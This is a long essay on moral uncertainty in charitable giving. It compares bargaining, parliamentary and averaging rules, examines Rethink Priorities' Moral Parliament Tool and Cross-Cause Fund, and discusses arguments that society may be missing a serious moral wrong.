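Nothing in morality determines what it would mean for theories to "fail to agree" inside one person's head, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the disagreement point as a modelling choice and look for one that makes the bargaining theory give sensible results. They consider the outcome of doing nothing, the worst available outcome according to each theory, and a "random dictator" lottery that selects each theory's preferred option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. Because they use the weighted product, splitting a theory into two identical copies, each with half the credence, changes nothing, and their version avoids the counting problem that affects My Favourite Theory.

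*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the donor's credence in it. The delegates bargain believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so a fringe option can't be chosen by luck. Members of a real parliament would soon learn that there is no lottery, but because these delegates are imaginary, we can assume they never do.

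Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates counts too, 10% that the welfare of all animals counts, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. Her favourite theory recommends the pie, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes. The example gives no scores, so this is a judgement about how the delegates would negotiate rather than a calculation. For a donor with actual numbers, the parliament needs something like the Nash product to produce an answer.

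Newberry and Ord also think that a parliament can find compromises that averaging misses. Suppose that option A scores 10 and 0 under two equally likely theories, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 and 4. C is never best on average, whatever the credences or units. But I doubt their delegates would choose it either, since an even lottery between A and B has an expected score of 5 under each theory. If C scores 7 and 7 instead, averaging and bargaining from a disagreement point of zero both select it over the same range of credences, between 30% and 70%.

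Kaczmarek and colleagues model the problem as a marketplace, building on the bargaining approach in Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). Each representative owns a share of the donor's resources equal to the donor's credence in her theory, and may spend it as she likes. Representatives trade only if both sides gain. The disagreement point is therefore the proportional split, and the donor departs from it only for a deal that every representative accepts. Because credence already determines each representative's share, Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original product, without weights.

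They regard this last difference as unimportant for their purposes, but it affects the numbers. In the 70/30 version of Procreation, the unweighted product puts 34% into fertility rather than 42%. Suppose Jane then notices that her utilitarianism comes in two versions that agree about everything at stake, with 35% credence in each, and gives each its own representative. The fertility share rises to 41%, although she has only counted her theories differently. Adding the weights would remove the problem, and I see no reason the marketplace model could not include them.

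When a choice cannot be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative lottery tickets instead of money. In Mining Safari, a coin toss between blocking A and blocking B is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving the shafts alone is worth 16 and 8, even on the printed figures, so the representatives agree to do that. In Trolley, they have nothing to trade. The donor could run the lottery and push George with 10% probability, or take the likelier option and not push him. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave this open, and report that one of them finds the lottery plausible while another finds it "wildly unattractive."

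The marketplace also limits how much morality can demand. If someone has a little credence in Singer's demanding view of giving and is otherwise confident that giving is optional, Singer's representative controls only a small share of their resources and has nothing to offer for the rest. The person may then give only that share, though they may also give everything.

### The three causes again

The donor from the earlier example has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in her three theories. Let h, n and x be the fractions of her budget that go to health, hens and extinction risk, and suppose that returns are linear. If disagreement means that she spends nothing, she should maximise

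(10h + 2x)^0.5 × (10h + 40n + 2x)^0.3 × (10h + 40n + 500x)^0.2

The maximum is at about 62% for health, 15% for hens and 22% for extinction risk. Other disagreement points give other budgets:

| If the representatives disagree | Health | Hen welfare | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| She spends nothing | 62% | 15% | 22% |
| Each theory gets its worst available outcome | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| She splits the money by credence | 50% | 30% | 20% |

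In the last row, the representatives cannot strike a bargain, because every reallocation makes things worse on at least one theory. Moving money from hens to extinction risk, for example, helps on the first and third theories but hurts on the second. The representatives therefore keep the 50/30/20 split. With linear returns, a random dictator lottery is worth exactly as much to each of them as this split.

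The hens' share is either 15% or 30%, depending on a stipulation that no moral theory supplies. This is a serious weakness in an approach meant to avoid arbitrary scales. I think the proportional split is the best motivated of the three starting points, since it at least rests on an account of who is entitled to what. But that account assumes that credence in a theory gives that theory something like property. Someone who doubts that a theory can own anything will see Proportionality as an assumption of the model rather than a result.

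All three starting points limit the influence of theories with small credences. In the earlier case, where averaging gave the whole budget to a theory with credence 0.01, bargaining from a starting point of no spending gives just under 1% of the budget to extinction risk.

Bargaining can improve on Proportionality when the donor finds a cause that several theories value. Suppose pandemic preparedness scores 6, 20 and 150 under the three theories. No theory ranks it first, and its average score of 39 is well below extinction risk's 101.6. But the 50/30/20 split is worth only 5.4, 17.4 and 117 to the three representatives, so they would all rather fund pandemic preparedness. Under the unweighted marketplace rule, it gets the whole budget. Such a cause must be fairly valuable to each representative. If two representatives have equal shares and neither sees any value in the other's favourite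 project, both will switch to a joint project only if each considers it at least half as good as their own favourite.

### Objections to bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the Nash product does not really capture the wish to split. Suppose a donor has equal credence in a theory that favours poverty relief and one that favours animals, and returns are linear. Under each theory, dividing the money equally has the same expected value as tossing a coin and giving everything to the winning cause, so the Nash product is the same too. Few people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss the coin. The objection applies equally to the marketplace version, whose representatives also maximise expected choiceworthiness. Perhaps these donors dislike the chance of having done no good at all, a kind of risk aversion that bargaining does not explain.

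The answer can also depend on how many decisions the donor considers at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is equally torn between two theories. On the utilitarian theory, killing the one is slightly better and extinction risk is by far the better cause. On the common-sense theory, killing is far worse and homeless people are a slightly better cause. If the theories' representatives bargain over the choices one at a time, they settle each with a coin toss. If they bargain over both together, each representative concedes the choice that matters less to her theory, so Jenny lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk. In the example, this outcome scores 9 out of a possible 10 on each theory. Averaging the same scores gives that outcome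 whether Jenny takes the choices separately or together.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the right set of options is the set of plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters together, so she should. Nobody can settle a lifetime of choices in one sitting, so the representatives need not bargain over that. For a donor, this probably means bargaining over a year's budget, or a giving plan for several years, rather than over each grant. A longer plan allows more trades. If work on extinction risk is most valuable this decade, the representative who favours it could borrow from the others and repay them later. But the donor would then have to repay a theory she might by then find less plausible, and nobody would enforce the debt.

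Because the parliament relies on voting, its preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three theories with equal credence rank three causes in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord accept that someone who faced these choices one pair at a time could go round in a circle, and that bundling the decisions together avoids this but makes them too complex to work through.

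Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's 2019 draft leaned towards averaging normalised scores rather than bargaining. The 2024 published version treats neither approach as clearly superior, which seems fair. Bargaining is most useful when theories share no scale, and in those cases averaging requires a normalisation method, which also involves an arbitrary choice.

### What people choose as a compromise

Much of the case for splitting rests on intuition, usually philosophers' own. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) instead asked adults in the United States. Participants imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise." The proposals cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or added years of life. In one typical choice, a proposal saved one group $1 per visit and the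 other two $101 each, while another saved every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

The researchers wrote the main scenarios using only the values 1, 51 and 101. The sum and the product disagree in only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios, so the team made sure to include some of those. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants. One group saw only the numbers, and the others also saw a bar chart whose areas matched the sums, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes matched the products, or both.

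When the product and the sum favoured different options, 54% of responses without charts were for the option with the highest product, compared with 67% to 76% of responses with charts. Only 11% to 18% were for the highest sum, below the 33% expected from random guessing. Participants who saw a chart designed to display sums still did not favour the highest sum. Participants also preferred the product to rules that penalise inequality directly or depend only on the worst-off group, when those rules favoured different options. The figures without charts are less reliable, because only 42% of those participants chose the best option even when the sum and the product agreed on it.

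This is good evidence about how Americans like to compromise between groups of people, but weaker evidence about moral theories. The question asked for a compromise, which may have steered people away from the largest total. More importantly, it can be unfair to give one group of patients $1 while others get $101, but a donor who ignores a false moral theory isn't being unfair to the theory. The donor may be unfair to the patients who might lose out, but averaging takes them into account too. So anyone who applies the result to moral uncertainty needs a separate reason to think that theories are owed fair terms.

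### Worldview diversification

The best-known practical relative of Proportionality is worldview diversification, which Holden Karnofsky set out in 2016. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, adopted this policy for the billions of dollars that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have promised to give away. A worldview is a set of moral and empirical commitments, such as the view that animals count for a great deal and that campaigns can change how farmers treat them. The policy is to put substantial resources behind each worldview that the organisation finds highly plausible, rather than put everything behind its best guess. Kaczmarek and colleagues call the published rationale somewhat imprecise, and the shares of resources do not strictly match credences in moral theories.

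Part of the rationale does not depend on any special theory of moral uncertainty. A funder of this size quickly uses up the best opportunities in a small field, so even someone who averages scores across theories would spread the money. But suppose that under each theory the value of funding a cause is its score multiplied by the logarithm of the money it gets. Averaging then divides the budget in proportion to the average scores of 10, 20 and 101.6, which gives health 8%, hens 15% and extinction risk 77%. A 50/30/20 split requires some further commitment to giving each worldview a fair share. Karnofsky also appealed to what people with different values would agree to if they did not know which of them would end up with the money, and to the benefit of building expertise in several fields.

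The obvious objection to diversification is that it gives up large gains. With linear returns, the 50/30/20 split has an average score of 31.3, less than a third of what spending everything on extinction risk would achieve. Ariel Simnegar made this objection on behalf of animal welfare in a 2023 EA Forum essay. He argued that, on plausible estimates of how much chickens matter, the best work for them was about a thousand times as cost-effective as the best work on human health, so Open Philanthropy should move most of its spending on near-term causes to animal welfare.

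Emily Oehlsen, who led the relevant grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, replied that the organization estimated the gap at the margin to be within one order of magnitude rather than three, and that a gap of that size was within the margin of error. Her reply rests on facts and moral weights, and it would fail if the larger estimate were right. A defender of bargaining could instead reply that "gains untaken" assumes a common scale. The representative of a worldview on which hens count for nothing gains nothing from better cages, so she has no reason to give up her share. This is a good reply unless the worldviews share a unit of value, as the theories in the three-cause example plausibly do.

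The split also depends heavily on where one worldview ends and the next begins. Suppose the donor with three causes decides that her first two theories are one near-term worldview, uncertain about animals, with a combined credence of 0.8. If she averages within it, health scores 10 and hens score 15, so the whole near-term share goes to hens. Her budget becomes 80% for hens and 20% for extinction risk, and health drops from half the budget to nothing, although none of her credences has changed. To defend the 50/30/20 split, she needs a reason to treat doubt about hens as a disagreement between worldviews rather than as ordinary uncertainty inside one. Sophie, who could not tell which kind of doubt she had about chickens, would struggle to give one.

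## What current models of cross-cause giving recommend

The scores in the three-cause example are invented. Anyone who wants to apply the same rules to real money needs figures for actual programmes, and few people work on supplying them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with teams in global health, animal welfare and AI, estimates that in 2025 only 2% of the resources effective altruism spent on setting priorities went to comparing specific opportunities across causes. The other 98% went into a two-step process, in which people divide money between causes by rough criteria such as importance and neglectedness, and then look for the best programmes inside each cause. (Rethink Priorities raises money for cross-cause research, so it has an interest in this estimate.)

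The organisation has built two models for making such comparisons. One is a teaching tool with imaginary projects, and the other now directs real donations.

### The Moral Parliament Tool

The teaching tool, released in 2024, lets a user set up a moral parliament like Newberry and Ord's, with worldviews in place of theories, and choose the rule for combining their views. Rethink Priorities describes each worldview with numbers between 0 and 1. The numbers represent how much humans, various animals and people not yet born count, whether preventing bad things matters more than creating good ones, and how much weight pleasure, flourishing and justice get. Each worldview also has a setting for risk. In the tool's Kantian worldview, for example, humans count fully and other animals not at all, only justice has value, and risk should be strongly avoided.

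The tool comes with 19 hypothetical projects. Each has a "scale", the good it would do if it succeeded and all its effects counted fully. Each also has chances of failing or backfiring, and shares of its benefits that go to humans, birds, future people and so on. Combining the two sets of numbers gives every project a score under every worldview.

One project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of threats to human survival in order to get safety laws passed. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project. Even so, when all worldviews have equal numbers of delegates, it does poorly under averaging, Nash bargaining and approval voting, in which delegates approve any budget close enough to their worldview's ideal. If its scale is ten times larger, averaging and bargaining favour it, but approval voting still does not. Making the future more valuable does not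 change the project's value on a worldview that counts only people alive now.

Rethink Priorities then tried to model effective altruists as a group. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, 67% identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other theories that judge acts by their consequences, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with duty-based ethics. The researchers gave two-thirds of the parliament's seats to forms of utilitarianism and the rest to views further from it. They offered the parliament nine projects, three from each major cause.

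| Rule | What the parliament funds |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Projects against global catastrophes |
| Averaging | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Projects in every cause, with little for standard health work |
| Moral marketplace or Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

No portfolio wins under most of the rules. The inputs are too rough for a donor to learn from the table which cause is best. The survey asked people which view they identified with most, so it measured how common each view is, not how unsure each person is. The researchers also had to guess at many of the seats, and they chose default scales that made the worldviews' rankings of projects look intuitive. But every row uses the same inputs, so the table is decent evidence that a donor could settle all her credences and still not know what to fund.

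### Davis's case against confidence in any one cause

Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, uses the disagreement between rules in a wider argument in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025). He thinks that nobody should be confident that preventing catastrophes, helping animals or relieving poverty is the best cause, because each conclusion depends on several philosophical premises and the evidence for them is weak.

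In his 2013 thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead tested five views about the value of creating people against twelve cases. Every view had trouble with at least one case. Beckstead favoured the view with the fewest problems, but acknowledged that a different set of cases might have favoured another view. Davis points out that someone else could weigh the same problems differently, and that the comparison gives no way to tell who would be right.

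Davis imagines biologists who have argued for decades over ten accounts of how life began. They disagree about methods as well as results, no decisive experiment is likely, and their careers depend on defending the theories they started with. Davis thinks an outsider should have a credence of not much more than 0.1 in any of the ten, and that even a biologist in the field could hardly justify more than 0.2. He thinks many of the questions behind cause prioritisation are about as unsettled, and some, such as how to compare welfare between species, have been studied far less.

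The choice of rule for combining ethical theories adds further uncertainty. Davis used the Moral Parliament Tool to model someone with credence in several theories, and found that the same moral and factual inputs can send at least 75% of the budget to any of the three main causes, depending on the rule. When he added a tenth project, on reducing the cruellest methods of pest control, the budget changed substantially under the Borda rule and a little under the others. He also argues that a good philosophical case for one of these rules is weaker evidence than a single randomised trial, and effective altruists rarely trust a single trial until others have repeated it.

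Choosing a rule with confidence might not settle much either. Suppose a donor has 10% credence in contractualism, roughly the view that right acts are those that nobody could reasonably reject. Davis imagines a second version that gives the same verdict on every act but assigns stakes 100,000 times higher. If the donor gives this version only 0.1% credence, it still has a thousand times as much influence as the ordinary version on an average weighted by credence. Normalising the scores would cancel the multiplier, but only some donors have a reason to normalise.

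Davis argues that defining effective altruism as the project of following consequentialism would not solve the problem, because consequentialists disagree too much with one another. He considers intuition and common sense even weaker evidence, since people can tell from common sense that extinction would be terrible, but not how much to spend on preventing it at the expense of malaria nets. He does not conclude that all choices are equally justified, because his doubts leave most comparisons within a cause intact.

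The argument is strong against anyone who claims to know which cause is best, but it is less useful for deciding how a donor should spend her money. Someone who averages can give everything to a cause while thinking it quite unlikely to be the best, as the three-cause donor does with extinction risk. Davis takes his doubts as a reason to diversify, but defers a full defence of that step. The comparison with biology may also overstate the practical difficulty, because a donor needn't know which of ten theories is true if eight of them favour the same grant. In Davis's own runs of the tool, though, the rules often disagreed.

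### How the Cross-Cause Fund divides a budget

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and passes them to eight existing funds. Two work on global health (one of them on lead poisoning), three on animal welfare, and one each on AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons. The model behind it also runs the Donor Compass, a free online quiz of four main questions that turns a person's moral and factual beliefs into a suggested split. An advanced mode lets users set every input.

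Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* sets out the calculation. The researchers run thousands to millions of simulations for each fund, which give a range of possible results per dollar in the fund's own units, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering averted. They then score each fund under several worldviews, each with its own credence. There were 14 at launch. A worldview in this model is a list of settings:

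- **Moral weights** convert the units into a common one. A year that a human lives with a disability has a weight of 1.
- **The probability of moral status** is separate from the weight. Suppose a campaign spares 1,000 chickens a year of suffering each. If there is a 50% chance that chickens feel nothing, and their suffering otherwise counts fully, the expected benefit is 500, the same as if chickens certainly suffered half as much as humans. Only in the first case might the campaign achieve nothing, so a risk-averse worldview gives it a lower score.
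- **A risk profile** turns the range of results into a single score. It can be the plain expected value or a lower figure that penalises a chance of doing nothing or doing harm.
- **A sceptical profile** shrinks the most extreme simulated results. One version gives less and less weight to anything above the 97.5th percentile.
- **Two discounts for time** apply to each of six periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years ahead. One covers effects that fade. The other covers cluelessness, the lack of any non-arbitrary ground for saying whether distant effects are good or bad.

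Each fund also has a multiplier for the effects of advanced AI, which might speed up the fund's work or make it pointless. At launch this was a flat 40% cut for funds outside AI. Davis wrote in the comments on the launch announcement that he based the figure on his own judgement and on informal answers from several people who work on cause prioritisation and AI, some of them at AI companies.

Finally, the model combines the worldviews using six aggregation methods, down from as many as nine at launch. Each method divides an assumed $200 million, $2 million at a time. Funds become less cost-effective at the margin as they receive money, so the next $2 million may go elsewhere. The model then averages the six budgets, weighted by Rethink Priorities' credence in each method.

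The donor with three causes could do the same. Averaging put her whole budget into extinction risk, My Favourite Theory put it all into health, and bargaining from a proportional split gave 50% to health, 30% to hens and 20% to extinction risk. If her credences in these methods are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively, her final budget is 45% for health, 15% for hens and 40% for extinction risk. This applies Proportionality to methods instead of moral theories. It stops any one method from determining the whole budget, but moving 0.1 of her credence from My Favourite Theory to averaging would still move a tenth of her money from health to extinction risk. Less has been written about how confident to be in a method than in a theory.

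### The split and the first grants

Rethink Priorities last revised the launch split for its *Cross-Cause Fund* on 18 May 2026. A commenter on the announcement put the share for animal welfare at 46%. Davis defended that share without disputing the number, so global health and catastrophic risks shared the other 54%. The organisation has since changed the model, so these figures may no longer hold. It posts the current split on the fund's home page, and says there that the division between AI, biological and nuclear funds is less certain than the rest.

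Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives three reasons for the large share for animals: animals are very numerous, some programmes help large numbers of them cheaply, and the results are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophes. The share stops growing because some worldviews give great weight to future people, because animals may matter far less than humans, and because animal funds run out of their best opportunities sooner than health funds do.

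Webster, in *Cross-Cause Fund*, reports that the first round of grants came to more than $700,000 and followed the recommended split. But the model calculated that split for $200 million, given in a hundred steps of $2 million, and it spreads the money partly because returns fall as more comes in. With $700,000, about a third of one step, returns would hardly fall, and the model's first step might look quite different from the average of all hundred. Rethink Priorities says that the ideal split depends on the amount given, but answers that each gift is part of a "megadonor" who has to consider the whole sum. The first round did not bring the total near $200 million, so this answer works if other donors make up the difference.

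### How far the numbers can move

Some of the inputs are very rough. In a comment on the forum copy of Rethink Priorities' grant announcement, *Cross-Cause Fund*, the researcher Laura Duffy explained how the team estimated the number of hens helped per dollar by campaigns against cages. The Humane League, which runs such campaigns, had reported 2 hens per dollar for 2015 to 2024. The team multiplied this by 6 to 15, because the campaigns may have brought reforms forward by years, then cut the result by 70%, because a dollar probably does less now than it did then. This gave a range of 3.6 to 9, which the team combined with an outside estimate of 2 to 44 to get a figure of about 10, with a range of 3.6 to 29. Duffy called the 70% a rough guess. Vasco Grilo, who often comments on such estimates, asked whether the outside estimate also needed a discount.

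Rethink Priorities lists the model's weaknesses. It regards the division of extinction risk between AI, biology and nuclear war as "genuinely uncertain", and says that small changes to it can shift large parts of the budget. The 97.5th percentile in the sceptical profile is a judgement call, and another threshold would have given a different answer. Theories that are not about consequences cause a deeper problem, because the model needs a single number for each option and a theory of duties may only forbid some acts. The model instead uses a stand-in designed to match the theory's recommendations without its reasoning. It leaves out virtue ethics altogether.

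In the comments at launch, the team promised a sensitivity analysis, which would show which of these choices matter most. The fund's FAQ still describes it as in preparation, but a few results have come out. Davis said that raising the AI discount from 40% to 90% leaves the animal share about the same and gives little more to AI. It lowers the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applies to biological and nuclear work. The weight on the distant future matters more. If effects beyond 500 years count at all, they make up almost all the expected value of preventing a catastrophe. At launch, five worldviews with 30% of the credence gave no weight to anything more than a century away, which kept those effects from deciding the whole budget. So the share for catastrophic risks depends a good deal on how much credence Rethink Priorities gives to such worldviews.

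### Disputes over animals and over the team

Grilo objected to how the Donor Compass handles animals. One answer to its first question is that only humans matter, which sets the value of every animal to zero. The next is that animals matter much less than humans, which sets a shrimp's capacity for welfare at 0.1% of a human's. He thought many reasonable people would fall between the two. For instance, if capacity for welfare were proportional to the number of neurons, a shrimp's would be about a millionth of a human's, a thousand times less than the lowest nonzero option. Davis replied that early testers had wanted a simple quiz, and that people with detailed views should use the advanced mode. This is fair to experts, but the quiz is for everyone else, and someone who thinks shrimp matter very slightly has to choose between two answers that could lead to very different budgets.

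Grilo's other objection applies to the fund itself. Hens outside cages need a different amount of feed, which changes how much land farmers use and so how many ants and termites live in the soil. He estimates that these effects are much larger than the benefit to the hens, but he does not know whether they are good or bad. Duffy answered that the model leaves out indirect effects in general, because nobody has a framework for estimating them evenly across all the funds. Grilo pointed out that the model does include effects more than 500 years away, which are hardly better understood. Duffy replied that researchers have worked out methods for estimating extinction risk and mostly agree that extinction would be bad, while nobody can say whether the effect on soil animals is even positive.

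That is a sensible reason to build the model in this order, but a weaker reason to trust the result, because leaving an effect out gives the same budget as setting it to zero. A donor who gives serious weight to insect welfare should probably be less confident in the hen campaigns than the model's result implies.

Nick Laing, another commenter, was worried that the researchers might be biased. He had asked an AI system to sort the team's published work by cause, and concluded that half of the researchers had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. Davis himself once helped manage the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which by Laing's account receives 13% of the money. Davis replied that the people Laing had listed were not the main contributors, that the project's leader had begun her career in global health, and that he had founded a global health charity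 himself. He said he considered no organisation in effective altruism unbiased on this question, which was why his team published its assumptions. He asked critics to name the inputs they thought were wrong.

Laing had at least checked the members of a relevant group. According to Rethink Priorities' *Our team*, it is one of the two groups that most of the project team comes from. He was also right that a model with so many judgement calls can be biased in one direction even if no single input looks wrong. But a researcher's past work is poor evidence of which way a particular number is biased, and Davis said he had heard the same complaint from supporters of all three causes. A second model, built by people with other backgrounds, would be a better test. Both men said they would welcome one, and Laing noted that nobody else is doing this work.

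### Concerns with no entry

Commenters also found gaps in what the model covers. One favours W. D. Ross's theory, which was not among the 14 worldviews. It holds that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and repaying kindness, and must weigh them case by case. A team member replied that they had not come across the theory but hoped the advanced mode could represent it. Grilo asked about grants for research to reduce the main uncertainties, such as how to compare welfare between species. The model includes no fund for such research, so it cannot recommend it, however uncertain the model's inputs are.

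The team can fill gaps like these once someone points them out, but nobody can point out a concern that nobody has conceived. Such a concern has no worldview that gives it weight, no fund working on it and no simulation of its effects. A Donor Compass built for the merchant of 1700 would have had no question about animals, and a sensitivity analysis would not have helped him, because it only varies inputs that are already in the model. Rethink Priorities could add a worldview called "something we have missed" and give it 5% credence, but the model would then need a score for each of the eight funds under that worldview, and nobody knows what those scores should be.

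## The argument that every society overlooks serious wrongs

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that liberal Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing it, though he does not claim to know what it is. If he is right, a credence of 5% in "something we have missed" would be far too low.

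Williams counts wrongdoing as a moral catastrophe if it is serious, large in scale and widely shared. If the wrong is a harm to people, it must be closer to death or slavery than to an insult. He has in mind a scale of about a million victims a year, roughly the rate at which the Nazis murdered Jews. Many members of society must also share the blame, as Americans who owned no slaves shared the blame for slavery by buying what slaves produced. A plague that nobody caused or could have stopped is therefore not a moral catastrophe, however many people it kills.

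The mistake behind a catastrophe can be moral or factual. Williams compares an antisemite who thinks genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus with one who believes in a Jewish plot to overthrow civilisation, and finds neither much guiltier than the other. The catastrophes he has in mind therefore include some that better science would expose, so a donor who wants to know how likely it is that present moral thinking has missed something can't simply use his probability.

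### The inductive argument

Williams's first argument generalises from history:

1. People can do grave wrong while sincerely following their own morality and their society's.
2. Almost every past society did so.
3. We are in much the same position to judge our values as those societies were to judge theirs.
4. So we are probably doing grave wrong too.

To support the first premise, Williams imagines a Nazi who honestly believed he was improving the human condition. His sincerity might reduce the punishment he deserved, but it would not make his life a moral success. Some philosophers reply that innocent mistakes are always excused. A donor can accept this, because she is concerned about the victims, who suffer just as much if the perpetrators are blameless.

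On the second premise, Williams challenges readers to name one other society that did not oppress people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, start needless wars or exploit foreigners, and routinely permit torture. He doubts there is one, though he admits he is not a historian and is mostly giving his impression. He also finds it hard to believe that all the crusaders, inquisitors and conquistadors who spoke of justice and honour were pretending.

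The argument depends most on its third premise. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they still crucified people and owned slaves. Williams's parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. If present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious rather than new, and he thinks it naive to assume that we happen to live at that moment. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) also treats the likeness between past and present as the more vulnerable assumption, but concludes that it would be very arrogant to claim a finished understanding of morality.

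### The disjunctive argument

In the second argument, which does not depend on history, Williams asks readers to imagine that all their political causes have succeeded. Society could still be wrong about who has moral standing, what harms people, which promises bind them, how to weigh people's competing claims, how to respond to injustice, which distant suffering it may ignore, or what it owes to future generations.

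In many of these areas, a society can err in either direction. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year for decades. If moral worth depends on consciousness, and a pig has a hundredth as much as a human, killing a hundred million pigs a year is as bad as killing a million people. If neither fetuses nor animals matter morally, American culture may be wrongly pressuring a million women a year to raise children from accidental pregnancies.

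Some of Williams's examples are weaker. He notes that over 800,000 American couples divorce each year after promising to stay together for life, but this is a catastrophe only if keeping promises matters about as much as not harming people. The argument can afford weak examples, though, because it needs only one of the possible errors to be real:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − chance of each error) ^ number of possible errors

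If there are 15 possible errors, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. With ten possible errors at 10% each, it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that finding one would not change the probability of the others. If they were perfectly correlated, either all or none would be real, and the chance of at least one would stay at 10%.

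We have some reason to expect moral errors to be correlated. According to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead’s writing on Bayesian Ethics*, Beckstead considers past moral error widespread, correlated and biased. People who discount anyone unable to complain, for example, may go wrong about animals and future generations for the same reason. But that bias would not explain a mistake about taxation or divorce. If errors were perfectly correlated, learning that prison sentences are too long would also prove that pigs matter. Errors in opposite directions, such as punishing too harshly and too leniently, cannot both be real, which slightly raises the chance that at least one error is real. If the ten errors form five such pairs, that chance is 67%.

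So independence is closer to the truth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some shared bias distorts our moral thinking. If it does, each of the ten errors has a 30% chance of being real, and if it doesn't, each has a 5% chance. Each error still has an overall chance of 10%, and the chance of at least one is 52%. In all these versions, the expected number of errors is one. Correlation raises both the chance that there are none and the chance that there are several.

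The result depends more on the chance given to each error. If ten independent errors each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is just under 10%, and it would take 69 to reach even odds. Williams thinks a full list would be much longer than 15 and that many entries deserve more than 5%. That seems right for questions like the moral status of animals, on which few people could justify being 99% sure.

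The argument is narrower than it first appears, because nearly everything on Williams's list is already taught in applied ethics courses. A donor can give credence to each of these possibilities, as she can to any known moral theory. Williams adds only a non-negligible chance of error on an issue nobody has raised. As an example, he suggests that the nerves joining the two halves of the brain may let a dominant mind in one half give orders to a subordinate mind in the other, rather than uniting the halves in one mind. If so, the United States contains some 300 million slaves whose boredom and frustration nobody has tried to relieve.

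### Cause X and future-proof ethics

In *Moral Progress and Cause X*, MacAskill (2016) used the inductive argument to set effective altruists the task of finding "Cause X", his name for one of the most important moral problems of our time that people have not yet clearly conceptualised. It might sound laughable now, as he thinks animal welfare and the risk of extinction did 200 years ago. He says it might also be something we know about but have given low priority for bad reasons.

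These two versions call for different searches, and MacAskill's main example does not distinguish between them. He says it did not occur to Aristotle, who devoted his life to ethics, that keeping slaves might be wrong, but in the *Politics* Aristotle argues against people who held that slavery was contrary to nature and unjust. Someone looking for the Cause X of ancient Athens could have found it by taking this minority opinion seriously, without inventing a new concept.

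Cause X also differs from a moral catastrophe in Williams's sense. An overlooked natural danger could be Cause X even if nobody had done anything wrong, and some moral catastrophes might offer a donor nothing useful to fund.

While MacAskill proposes looking for particular missed problems, Karnofsky, in *Future-proof ethics*, looks for a way of making moral decisions that will still seem right after much more moral progress. He thinks that common sense has a terrible record because people absorb their intuitions from those around them. Some of those intuitions are self-serving, some reflect fashion, some are disgust at unfamiliar people, and some come from confusion about complex situations. His alternative has three parts:

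- **Systemisation** means deriving moral judgements from a few principles that people have examined closely, rather than judging each case by feel.
- **Thin utilitarianism** requires consistent weights for comparing any two benefits or harms, so that enough small benefits can outweigh a large harm. Karnofsky bases this on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.
- **Sentientism** counts every being that can feel pleasure or suffer, including animals and perhaps some AI systems.

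As evidence, Karnofsky cites Jeremy Bentham, a utilitarian who died in 1832. Bentham wanted to abolish slavery, give women equal rights and decriminalise homosexual acts, and he argued that animals' suffering counts. Karnofsky has reservations about this evidence and tends to compromise between future-proof ethics and common sense.

Bentham's record suggests that the approach is good at finding beings whom others wrongly exclude, but it would be less useful against other kinds of error. If the great wrong of our time were breaking promises or destroying something valuable that feels nothing, a system that counts only the welfare of sentient beings would fail to identify it. A moral principle also cannot correct a false picture of nature, such as the one that kept people from worrying about extinction for most of history.

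### Why some concerns came late

Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but Moynihan (2020) argues in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that human extinction is a different and much newer idea. In the old stories, the end has a moral point, and something of value survives in an afterlife, in the gods or in a new creation. The idea that humans might vanish for good while the universe continues is only a few centuries old.

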